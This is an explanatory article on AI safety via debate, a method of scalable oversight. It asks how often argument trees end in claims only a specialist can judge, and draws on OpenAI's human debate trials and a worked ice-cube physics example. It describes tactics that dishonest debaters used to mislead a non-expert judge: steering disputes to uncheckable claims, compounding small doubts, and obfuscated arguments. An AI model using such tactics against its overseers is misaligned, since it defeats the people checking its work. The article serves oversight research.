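# How often arguments broken into small claims end in claims only a specialist can judge

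## What is an argument tree, and when does a claim at its end need a specialist?

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People rate a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs that earn high ratings. The method needs raters who can tell good work from bad, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can do this. People can do some tasks themselves, and can therefore demonstrate them. There are other tasks they cannot do but can recognise when a machine does them well. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it fell over. In a third group of tasks, people cannot recognise a good result either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle to spot. Researchers call supervising systems at this level scalable oversight, which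 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising systems whose intelligence exceeds that of humans.

Ratings from people who cannot judge the work can do harm. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out that a physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has every reason to be lazy and wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many choices with several defensible options, as well as unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished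 product as a whole.

An argument tree is a claim together with the smaller claims that support it, the still smaller claims that support those, and so on. A leaf is a claim at the end of a branch, which somebody judges directly without breaking it down further. If each claim follows from the ones beneath it, a supervisor who can judge the leaves can vouch for the claim at the top without understanding the whole argument.

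Debate is a way of using such a tree without reading all of it. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Both debaters are meant to be AI systems that learn by playing against each other. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and Alice has no reply. The full tree would also cover beaches, temperatures and the cost of flights, but the debate follows one branch down to its leaf, a fact about passport offices that the judge can look up. One branch can stand in for the tree only if both debaters are strong, because each then picks the line of argument most likely to win. The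 method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show where that is true.

People who argue freely do not stay on one branch of an argument. In OpenAI's trials with physics questions, the dishonest debaters, who had been assigned a wrong answer, often moved away from points that were going badly for them. Barnes and colleagues responded by adding recursion to the rules. One disputed claim becomes the whole subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In their demonstration, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. The next round concerns only the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five primes and the honest one claims four. The round after that concerns whether there are two primes or one between 5 and 10, which a judge can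 settle by counting.

The 2018 paper describes the same game at a scale where it is useful. Alice says how many primes lie below some huge number. Bob names the half of the range in which her count is false, she splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. A range of a million numbers shrinks to one in about twenty steps, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

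The newest protocols keep this shape. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and Bob picks one to pursue, unless he can show that her split is so fragile that small errors in the sub-claims would overturn it. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies the idea to code review, where one system writes a program, another looks for flaws, and the human judge has to understand only one narrow claim about one piece of the code. Even a narrow claim can be hard to judge, though. Most people could not say whether two threads in a ten-line function can block each other forever.

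### A dispute that ends at a pixel

Irving and colleagues also built a game in which the last step needs no arithmetic. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. One tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They may say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each may also reveal one pixel per game, and this is the only information that cannot be false.

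Suppose Alice honestly says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't concede that there is an eye there, so he says that the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Each answer commits Bob to more detail and shrinks the area of disagreement, until they disagree only about the colour of a single pixel and Alice reveals it. The limit of one revealed pixel rarely constrains the debaters, because a debater who lets a false claim about a colour pass without revealing the pixel has in effect conceded the claim.

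The evidence from this game is thin. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest debater usually won in informal play, and they left formal trials for later. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a call for experiments with human debaters and judges, were more cautious. They pointed out that a judge can spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which works only because human liars are slow. The 2018 paper does contain one measured result, from a machine version with handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won on 88.9% of images. The experimenters had already trained the classifier to read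 digits from a few pixels, so it was competent to judge the last step before the game began.

The human judge in the cat-or-dog game has a similar advantage. That judge lacks only access to the photograph, and can read a revealed pixel as well as the debaters can. A layperson who is given a chest X-ray still cannot read it. Experimenters use "non-expert judge" both for people who lack access to the material and for people who lack the training to interpret it, but success with the first kind is weak evidence about the second. Even the pixel requires some knowledge from the judge, because a green dot is evidence against the dog only to someone who knows roughly what eyes and lawns look like, as every adult does.

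### What the theory assumes about the judge

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem takes. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If one debater submits an answer x for H to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. The verdict is yes if some x makes H(q, x) = 1. If a second debater replies with y, the verdict is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. If the two alternate for a number of moves that grows polynomially with the length of the question, and both play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems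 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. These include counting primes over an exponentially large range and playing perfect Go with a limit on turns. A limited judge can therefore settle questions far harder than any it could answer alone. But this result requires H to return the correct bit at the last step, whatever claim the debaters bring there. If a person replaces H, we have to assume that the person can judge that claim correctly. Irving and colleagues described the complexity arguments as "analogies only".

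Later theory has reduced the judge's workload but kept the assumption. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to the one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Li and colleagues observe that every earlier theoretical treatment of debate models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no, and they use the same model. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real person would judge that last step correctly.

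### Facts that the judge can check

Irving and Askell made this assumption a requirement. One of the nine properties they wanted in a task for debate experiments is that the judge can check some facts, either by recognising them as true when a debater presents them or by looking them up. Their limiting case, in which the judge can check nothing, is a coin toss that two debaters see and the judge does not. One debater says heads, the other says tails, and the judge learns nothing however long they debate. For a debate between physicists before a lay judge, Irving and Askell suggested that the debaters might quote a sentence or a paragraph from Wikipedia, which would serve the same purpose as the pixel in the picture game.

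Having "some" checkable facts is a weak condition, though. Recursion seems to need the checkable facts to be where the dispute ends, and the dishonest debater may influence where that is. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, the experimenters let the dishonest debater choose which disputed claim to pursue, to be conservative. If a tree has a hundred leaves that anyone could check and one that only a radiologist could check, a dishonest debater has an obvious reason to steer the dispute to that one, provided that the false answer can depend on it.

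### Expert-only leaves

The radiologist's claim is an expert-only leaf, meaning that specialists settle it reliably and non-specialists, with the time and tools they have, do not. Whether a leaf is expert-only depends on who judges it, how long they have, which tools they use, and how often they must be right. Let *a* be the accuracy that the experimenter requires, *p*<sub>S</sub> the share of specialists who judge the leaf correctly, and *p*<sub>N</sub>(*t*, *K*) the share of non-specialists who do so in time *t* with tools *K*. The leaf is expert-only when *p*<sub>S</sub> ≥ *a* > *p*<sub>N</sub>(*t*, *K*). Barnes and colleagues set a similar requirement for whole debates, aiming for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

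A claim at the end of an argument tree doesn't need a specialist just because it uses unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, that narrows to one inference about "free functors". The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows basic mathematics but not what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and they also worried that a debater might slip in a statement that merely looks logical.

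Whether a leaf is expert-only depends on the conditions set for the judge. One example is the claim that 2,021 is prime, the sort of leaf at which a counting debate ends. If the judge is a member of the public with one minute, no tools and a required accuracy of 90%, this leaf is expert-only. The judge tries 3, 7 and perhaps 11, finds no factor, and will probably say "prime". A number theorist sees at once that 2,021 is 45² − 2², which is 43 × 47, so the claim is false.

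Whether this leaf is expert-only depends on the judge, the time allowed, the tools available and the accuracy required. A teenager who enters mathematics competitions is not a specialist, but knows the difference-of-squares trick and can answer within the minute. Given an hour instead, the original judge can do the necessary fourteen divisions in their head, since 43 is the largest prime they need to try. With a printed table of primes, they can answer in seconds. If 60% of the public, given one minute and no tools, say "not prime", many of them guessing, then the leaf is expert-only at a required accuracy of 90% but not at 55%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

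This leaf is easy to judge because a mechanical procedure settles it. Irving and Askell mention a harder question, whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. An extra hour or a reference book would probably help much less with that question.

### Other reasons a leaf goes unsettled

A judge can also fail at a leaf for reasons unrelated to specialist knowledge, such as ambiguous wording. In the prime-counting debate, a dishonest debater can claim there are five primes up to 10 by counting three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7). The second count is right if "between" includes 5, but 5 is then counted twice. A number theorist could not judge that count any better than anyone else until someone said what "between" meant. Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, in which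 a debater questions a version of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That version does not know which claim was attacked later, so it has to settle on one reading.

The judge may also be careless. OpenAI's researchers found that workers hired through an online marketplace rushed through their tasks. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test for finding judges who pay attention but are not specialists. It admitted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which deals with a different protocol, makes the same distinction mathematically, using separate rates for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

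And sometimes the experts do not know either. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, the toy spring. Video showed plainly what the spring did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why, so any leaf about the cause would have defeated everyone. (An obfuscated argument, a long one that both debaters know is wrong somewhere although neither can locate the flaw, is different again: there the trouble is in finding the bad leaf at all.)

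A single wrong verdict in one debate could fit any of these explanations. An experimenter can tell them apart by giving the same leaf, in the same words, to specialists and to non-specialists who have passed an attention check. If the specialists disagree, either the wording is loose or nobody knows the answer, and clearer wording will usually show which. If the attentive non-specialists do as well as the specialists, the earlier judge was careless. The leaf is expert-only if the specialists get it right and the attentive non-specialists still get it wrong.

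## What did the early human-only debates find at the ends of their arguments?

In 2018 no AI system could argue in ordinary language well enough for a debate experiment, so researchers at OpenAI had people play both debaters and the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe a few informal trials on theoretical computer science. Two colleagues who knew the field debated, one of them lying, and a layperson judged. This judge lacked training in the subject, whereas the judge in the cat-or-dog game lacked only access to a photograph.

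### Two debates about computer science

One debate asked whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve without randomness. BPP contains those that a fast algorithm can solve using random coin flips, as long as it is right at least two-thirds of the time. Running such an algorithm a hundred times and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right one. If the classes are equal, coin flips are never needed to solve these problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes are equal, but nobody has proved it.

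The debaters could point to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. They wrote the transcript with a layperson in the room who barely intervened, then showed it to several other laypeople, who could get no clues from anyone's face or voice. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar. Irving and Askell attribute this to a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater could easily have corrected had they known what the judge was thinking.

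The judge in this case failed because they misread the question, not because they lacked specialist knowledge. The debate therefore doesn't show whether a layperson who understood the question could have settled the final claim.

In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, which means deciding whether a circuit built from "and", "or" and "not" gates has any setting of its N inputs that makes the output true. The dishonest debater said it takes about N² steps, which is fast. The honest debater said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially with N. Nobody has proved this, so the "correct" answer was the one both debaters believed. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The transcript could be up to 3,000 words long, and the experimenters wanted later judges to get through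 it in 15 to 20 minutes.

The judge spent much of the early debate asking what the words meant. The debaters then saw that they could discuss either the proof that a quantum computer needs about 2<sup>N/2</sup> steps if it can run the circuit but not look inside it, or a fast algorithm that the dishonest debater claimed to know. They discussed the algorithm, as the dishonest debater had urged, saying that it would be easier to argue about than a proof of impossibility.

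The algorithm depends on amplitudes, which are numbers a quantum computer assigns to every possible setting of the inputs. The square of a setting's amplitude is the probability of finding the computer in that setting. The dishonest debater proposed to start with everything on the all-zeros setting, let a little amplitude leak towards the setting that solves the problem, and check constantly that the computer was in one of those two settings. The honest debater objected that each step adds only a minute amount, so the process would take exponentially long. The dishonest debater replied that each step multiplies the amplitude, so it grows quickly. When the judge asked both to show the calculation, one debater admitted to never having done it and asked for an adjournment, but they decided to continue without one. The honest debater had already conceded that the dispute depended on this calculation,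 and that without working through it, it was impossible to say which part of the opponent's version was wrong. Soon afterwards the judge wrote, "There's a lot going on here that's over my head," and asked for a piece of evidence or simple claim that would settle the matter.

The honest debater found one in Wikipedia's page on unitarity, the rule that a quantum process must keep the probabilities of all outcomes adding up to one. The dishonest debater had defined each step as subtracting a small amount from one amplitude and adding the same amount to the other, and the honest debater showed that the squares then no longer add up to one. A judge can check this with a pocket calculator. Suppose the amplitudes are 0.1 and 0.995, whose squares sum to one. If a step moves 0.01 from the second to the first, they become 0.11 and 0.985, and the squares sum to about 0.98. (The honest debater wrote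 a plus sign where the opponent's definition calls for a minus, which would make the sum 1.02. The contradiction survives, but neither the opponent nor the judge remarked on the slip.)

The dishonest debater's last reply was harder for a layperson to judge. The debater said that after each step, we measure the computer and rescale the amplitudes. This is partly true, because a measurement does rescale them. To reject the reply, the judge has to know that the step before the measurement must keep the sum at one without rescaling. The honest debater asserted that the laws of physics hold at every moment, and the debate then ran out of words.

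By the definition given earlier, that last claim looks like an expert-only leaf. Yet every judge identified the liar, including those who only read the transcript afterwards. Perhaps they followed the point about measurement. They may also have noticed an inconsistency that the honest debater had pointed out and that takes no physics to spot. The dishonest debater first claimed to have given exact values for every step, then said that the matrix describing a step was too big to write down. Irving and Askell report the verdicts but not the reasons for them, and say that nobody should treat the transcript as real data. The correct verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the judges could settle the leaf. If the judges relied on the liar's clumsiness, they would do worse against a better liar, and Irving and Askell worried that experts may have practice only in telling the truth about their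 subject.

### Physics debates that would not narrow

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same thing at greater length with physics questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a good grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating cube displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried reading-comprehension questions, where the debaters see a whole text and the judge sees only quotations. They preferred physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, and they thought debate would have to overcome that difficulty.

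The team first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, a large number of online workers would read the transcripts and pick a winner, and the team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The first was workers' accuracy before reading anything. The second, more demanding, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation for either the correct answer or a wrong one. The team gave this plan up, partly because the workers hurried. But even "very smart and motivated judges", who could question the debaters and spent about an hour, did not reliably find the right answer. The team then stopped comparing against baselines and set the target of more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes. This was quicker to measure, and they wanted honesty to have an advantage that any participant could feel.

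The hour-long debates that Barnes and colleagues describe never got down to a final small claim. Able people with plenty of time still could not judge them, but this isn't evidence that the final claims needed a specialist. In one debate, the honest debater asks whether the water level would still be unchanged if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understands the question but asks what "density varying" means to play for time, then slips in a new question to regain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. In many of the debates, both sides kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words.

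Barnes later gave a reason why smarter judges would not have fixed this. In an April 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, she imagined someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener does not understand at all. Each physicist says the other's argument has a flaw. However carefully the listener follows the wording, they cannot tell from it which flaw to look into. The debaters do know this, so the rules of the debate have to make use of their knowledge.

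The honest debater could also lose without the argument containing a single difficult claim. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in a misleading way and say only true things within that framework, so a judge who checked each statement would find nothing wrong and still reach the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking that framework instead of making their own case. The team therefore had both sides present their arguments simultaneously, and attack each other's simultaneously as well.

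### What the structured rules gave the judge

The team meant recursion to guarantee that a debate would end at a small piece of the argument. In every round, each debater states a position and supports it with two to four claims, all in at most 250 characters, or about forty words. Each then has another 250 characters for objections. The opponent can concede or challenge each objection, and one challenged objection starts the next round. When the debate reaches its depth limit or the debaters stop challenging objections, the judge decides the last round. The judge is told that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and truthful.

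Barnes and colleagues gave the judge the text of every round, because the last round can be impossible to understand without the earlier ones. Forty words is also very little space to explain a physical concept to someone new to it. In one debate about icebergs, Barnes told Filan, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice together with the air bubble inside it and sometimes for the ice alone. Each statement looked reasonable by itself, but the argument depended on the switch. A physicist given only the last round would have had the same trouble as the judge, so the final claim was badly worded rather than one that needed an expert to judge. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which an earlier copy of the debater has to say what a phrase meant.

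The choice of questions also affects what we can infer about how often arguments end in claims only a specialist can judge. Barnes and colleagues wanted puzzles that attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, and that have no single decisive argument. They avoided formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work there. They did not expect debate to work when a debater can offer evidence but no explanation, so they also avoided questions that debaters could answer only from observation, and dropped the slinky puzzle for that reason.

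Each of these choices made sense for improving a set of rules, but together they removed many questions whose last steps anyone could check, and many that would have ended in "experience shows that this happens". If someone counted the expert-only final claims in these physics debates, the count would apply to the puzzles between these two kinds, and it would be hard to say whether the figure for science at large is higher or lower.

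By December 2020 the judge decided which debater's answer to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true. Barnes and Christiano had found truth hard to use as a standard because some sentences, such as "the King of France is bald", have no clear truth value. Each debater supported their answer with smaller questions and answers, and could give answers as probabilities. A debater who chose where the debate went next lost a small part of their score, because otherwise a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never reach something the judge understood. This penalty works only if the smaller questions eventually lead to something the judge can understand.

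The wording of some puzzles left the debaters unsure what was being asked, so the team also added a "question-definer", who answers queries about the wording without seeing the debate or the correct answer. The question-definer should know no more physics than the judge. The judge therefore no longer has to settle disputes about what a puzzle means.

The other change was the screening test for judges, which required full marks in critical reasoning and at least one mistake in easy physics. This is a reasonable way to find people who can follow an argument and don't already know the answer, but it defines non-experts loosely. Someone who missed one easy problem would pass, and so would someone who missed them all, though the two could differ a great deal in which leaves they can settle. Barnes and Christiano give no accuracy figures for the judges who passed.

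### Trees with thirty claims and few ends

The most detailed evidence about the ends of arguments comes from trees that the team drew for its physics puzzles. Each node in a tree is a question with two answers, the honest debater's and the dishonest debater's, and the questions beneath it are together supposed to decide it. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees for honest arguments. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, which suggests that a finished tree would have more than 60. The tree for a puzzle called "Three bergs" had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf, or end point.

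The team attributed this length to the expert having concepts that the layperson lacks. Only one branch had ended when they stopped drawing, so we can't use the tree to estimate how often a branch ends in a claim only a physicist could judge.

At the leaves the debates did reach, the small size of the disagreement matters more than the vocabulary. The debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater there, the judge often needs to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable.

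The scoring rule explains a threshold of about that size. It rewards debaters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Suppose a claim is true, and the honest debater gives it a probability of 99.9% while the dishonest debater gives it 96%. If the judge treats the claim as true, the honest debater scores higher by ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04. If the judge treats it as false, the honest debater scores lower by ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7. A judge whose confidence in the claim is *q* therefore favours the honest debater on average only if 0.04*q* > 3.7(1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be above about 98.9%. If the honest debater says 99.99%, the threshold rises to 99.3%.

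The dishonest debater only needs to dispute each claim slightly because small doubts compound. If an answer depends on 17 independent claims, each with a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.96<sup>17</sup>, or almost exactly one half. A 4% doubt about each claim is enough to cut confidence in a well-supported answer to about 50%, and the judge has to decide whether that 4% doubt is justified.

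Whether a leaf counts as expert-only depends on the accuracy required. If laypeople judge a claim about buoyancy correctly 95 times in 100 and physicists 999 times in 1,000, anyone can judge it to 90% accuracy, but only a physicist can judge it to the 99% required in trees like these. If physicists managed only 97%, nobody could meet that standard. Because a longer argument requires greater accuracy on each claim, it can have more expert-only leaves even if no single claim is harder. Testing a judge to the 99% standard would also take a lot of work, since an experimenter would have to see about 300 correct judgements in a row to be 95% sure that the judge makes mistakes on fewer than one in a hundred such claims.

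The "Three bergs" tree also contains the closest example in these reports of a leaf that only an expert could judge. According to the notes on the tree, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide node 9, because whoever wrote the tree had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages would be available to quote. The debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in the water and buoyancy in the air.

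This was a designer's prediction of what a judge would do, and no judge gave a verdict. It is still informative because the remedy was to rewrite the argument. The honest answer to the puzzle stayed the same, but one way of supporting it led to a claim the judge could not be expected to accept, while another might avoid that claim. Whether an argument ends in claims only an expert can judge therefore depends partly on how skilfully the honest debater divides it up, and on whether they have checked beforehand what they can quote. A frequency measured with hurried debaters would be too high for careful ones.

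The trees for dishonest arguments end differently. Barnes and Christiano drew three of them, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and thought they could construct one for every physics question they had studied. The dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a smaller claim that sounds sensible and has about an even chance of being true, and repeats this many times. In their formal logic version, a debater defending a false statement F picks a statement A whose truth neither debater knows, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false. The debater then defends each in the same way, using two more unknown statements. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

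In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which small claim is false, so the honest debater can only guess which branch to pursue, and nearly every guess ends at a true statement. A physicist would approve that statement just as a layperson would, so losing such a debate is no evidence that it needed a specialist. From the outside, though, the loss looks the same as one caused by the judge's lack of expertise, because both involve a non-expert judge, a long technical argument and a wrong verdict.

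### How far to trust the observations

The people who made these observations also designed the rules, wrote many of the arguments and decided what a judge could be expected to understand. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work, which she described as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models. She said the team had come up with a number of dishonest trees, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone who practised could get good at producing them. She was pessimistic herself, but she did not think they had established this in a way that other people should necessarily believe.

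Barnes and colleagues ran debates until one failed, worked out why, changed the rules and started again. They looked for the easiest questions on which debate should have worked but didn't. This is a good way to find faults, but it means the published cases are mostly failures and overrepresent difficult last claims, since a debate that ended at an easy claim had little chance of being written up. On the other hand, the debaters were people with limited practice in lying, and a system trained on millions of debates might find a difficult last claim more often than they did.

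None of the three reports includes a count of final claims sorted by who could judge them. Making one would require showing each final claim to physicists as well as to the screened judges. In the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the parts of the opponent's argument, as a person would who knew only that the conclusion was false. A reader of the December 2020 update asked whether the team had tried something similar by showing such transcripts to other experts to see if they could do better. "Not systematically," Barnes replied. She said she would be excited to see people run those experiments, but cautioned that a machine might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it.

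## Why can an expert be sure of something that no short argument will show a layperson?

The people who drew those trees could answer each puzzle in a sentence or two, but when they wrote the same answers out for a layperson, they had thirty claims before the trees were half finished. Barnes and Christiano think this gap is general. There are many questions on which an expert can reasonably be 90% confident, but they argue there are far fewer on which the expert could write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies 90% confidence and whose every step a layperson can verify.

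Barnes and Christiano give two reasons, though only as an impression and without figures. Experts have concepts that pack a lot of reasoning into a few words, so an argument that can't use them is longer. Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked well for them many times, even if they can't derive it from anything simpler.

### Two ways of knowing

A working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or arithmetic. The other is learning from data, where someone sees many cases and generalises from them.

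Only step-by-step reasoning breaks down naturally into small claims. Each line of a calculation follows from the lines before it, so a judge can check line 40 without understanding line 90. But a belief learned from cases gets only a little support from each one, and the person who holds it has usually forgotten most of them.

In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater says that people get a certain kind of physics problem right more often by using conservation of energy than by adding up the forces. The debater bases this on having solved many problems and has no logical argument for it. The opponent replies that, in their experience, forces work better. A judge who has never solved physics problems can't check either claim.

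Expert knowledge usually combines derivation and intuition. A physicist can derive a great deal from conservation of energy, but the sense of when to use it doesn't come from any derivation.

### An ice cube, unfolded

A physicist can give a short answer to the puzzle about the ice cube with a large air bubble. The cube pushes aside its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space the cube took up under the surface.

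That answer doesn't satisfy everyone. *Thinking Physics* also has a version with three baths full to the brim, each with an iceberg in it. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water and the third an iron railway spike. The book's answer is that the first two baths stay full and the level in the third falls. A forum user called neorich followed this answer for the water pocket and the spike but got stuck on the air bubble. It is natural to think that if a bubble under the water disappears, the water must drop to fill the gap.

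Suppose the cube contains 90 grams of ice and a bubble of 10 cubic centimetres. The ice takes up about 98 cubic centimetres, so the cube takes up 108. It floats with 90 below the surface and 18 above, whereas without the bubble it would have 90 below and 8 above. The bubble makes the cube float higher but doesn't change the volume under water.

A layperson who doesn't want to take the physicist's word for it needs something like the following tree, in which claims 4a to 4d support claim 4.

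| Claim | How a layperson could check it |
|---|---|
| 1. Ice weighs the same after it melts. | Weigh a sealed jar of ice before and after. |
| 2. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. | Look up the density of air and multiply: about 0.012 grams. |
| 3. Ninety grams of water fill 90 cubic centimetres. | Weigh a measured amount of water. |
| 4. A floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water. | No quick check by reasoning, so unfold it. |
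| 4a. If the cube sinks a millimetre, it gives up energy in proportion to its weight. | Compare lowering a light bag with lowering a heavy one. |
| 4b. The water it pushes out gains energy in proportion to the weight of water already pushed aside. | Multiply out the sides of the cube. |
| 4c. The loss and the gain match only when the two weights are equal. | Compare 4a with 4b. |
| 4d. A floating object settles where the total energy is lowest. | Take it on trust. |
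| 5. So the meltwater fills exactly the space the cube filled under the water. | Follow it from claims 1 to 4. |

Claim 5 is the easiest to picture. In *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted*, Walorski asks the reader to imagine lifting out the ice and leaving a hole in the water. If the ice weighs one ounce, filling the hole takes exactly one ounce of water, which is what the ice becomes when it melts. But this picture assumes claim 4.

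Mike W., in *Melting ice Level*, says claim 4 is true because the arrangement makes the total gravitational energy as small as possible. Claims 4a to 4d explain this in detail. When a cube sinks a millimetre deeper, it pushes a layer of water one millimetre thick from under its base up to the surface. This takes energy equal to the weight of the layer times the depth of the base, which is the same as the weight of the water the cube has pushed aside times one millimetre. If the cube weighs more than that water, it sinks further, and if it weighs less, it rises.

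A patient reader can follow this argument as far as claim 4d, that things settle where their energy is lowest. The physicist could go on to explain that claim using friction and conservation of energy, but conservation of energy rests on a very large number of experiments, most of which neither the physicist nor the layperson has done. Many laypeople would accept claim 4d because balls roll downhill, but they might just as readily accept a false principle that sounds similar, such as that a floating object settles where the least water touches it.

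A layperson can avoid this by testing claim 4. They can fill a jug to the brim, float something in it and weigh the water that spills over. Most people would be convinced after doing this with ten different objects. But they would then believe claim 4 because they had seen it hold in many cases, just as the physicist does, though the physicist has seen more. Whether claim 4 is an expert-only leaf therefore depends on whether the judge has a jug and half an hour to test it, or only ten minutes to read.

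The physicist's answer also leaves things out. The University of Illinois' *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007), a physics department's reply to a fifteen-year-old, adds that melting ice cools the water, which shrinks slightly and lowers the level. If 300 cubic centimetres of water cool from 20°C to 5°C, they lose about half a cubic centimetre. Barnes and colleagues mention that air also holds the iceberg up slightly. For this cube, that effect raises the level by about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre, or a fifth of a drop. In seawater the level would rise by more than two cubic centimetres, because the 90-gram cube displaces only about 88 cubic centimetres of seawater but melts into about 90 of fresh water.

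Each of these is a true objection to the word "exactly", and each becomes another branch if an opponent raises it. The physicist knows from experience that they don't matter to the puzzle, but the layperson can only find out by checking their sizes one at a time.

The physicist can use the same concept for the other baths. A 79-gram spike frozen into the iceberg makes it push aside an extra 79 cubic centimetres of water. Once the ice has melted and the spike lies on the bottom, it pushes aside only its own volume, about 10 cubic centimetres, so the level falls. A layperson who had worked through the whole table for the bubble would need several more claims to reach this conclusion.

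### What it costs to expand a leaf

If the judge has to accept or reject the physicist's answer whole, the tree has one leaf, and it is expert-only. If the physicist states only claims 1 to 5, one leaf in five is expert-only for a judge with no jug. If the physicist then breaks claim 4 into smaller claims, one leaf in eight is expert-only. The proportion has fallen from 100% to 12.5%, but the judge still has to take one claim on trust.

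The share of leaves that only an expert can judge means little unless we know how far the trees were expanded. An experimenter could halve it by splitting the easy claims into smaller easy claims. The share of trees with at least one expert-only leaf is harder to manipulate this way, although it also falls when debaters have the time and skill to break down the difficult claims.

Expanding the tree also means that each leaf must be judged more accurately, as in the physics trees. So a debater who replaces an expert-only leaf with many simpler ones may make some of the other leaves expert-only.

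*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about debate and computational complexity, describes the same trade-off for machines. It distinguishes steps that an AI system can judge from steps that a human can judge. The same computation may take only a few steps of the first kind but many of the second.

The post bounds the number of extra steps using the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is a computation, and so is whatever the AI system does. On this assumption, any machine computation can be broken into steps small enough for a human to follow, and the human version is longer by at most a polynomial.

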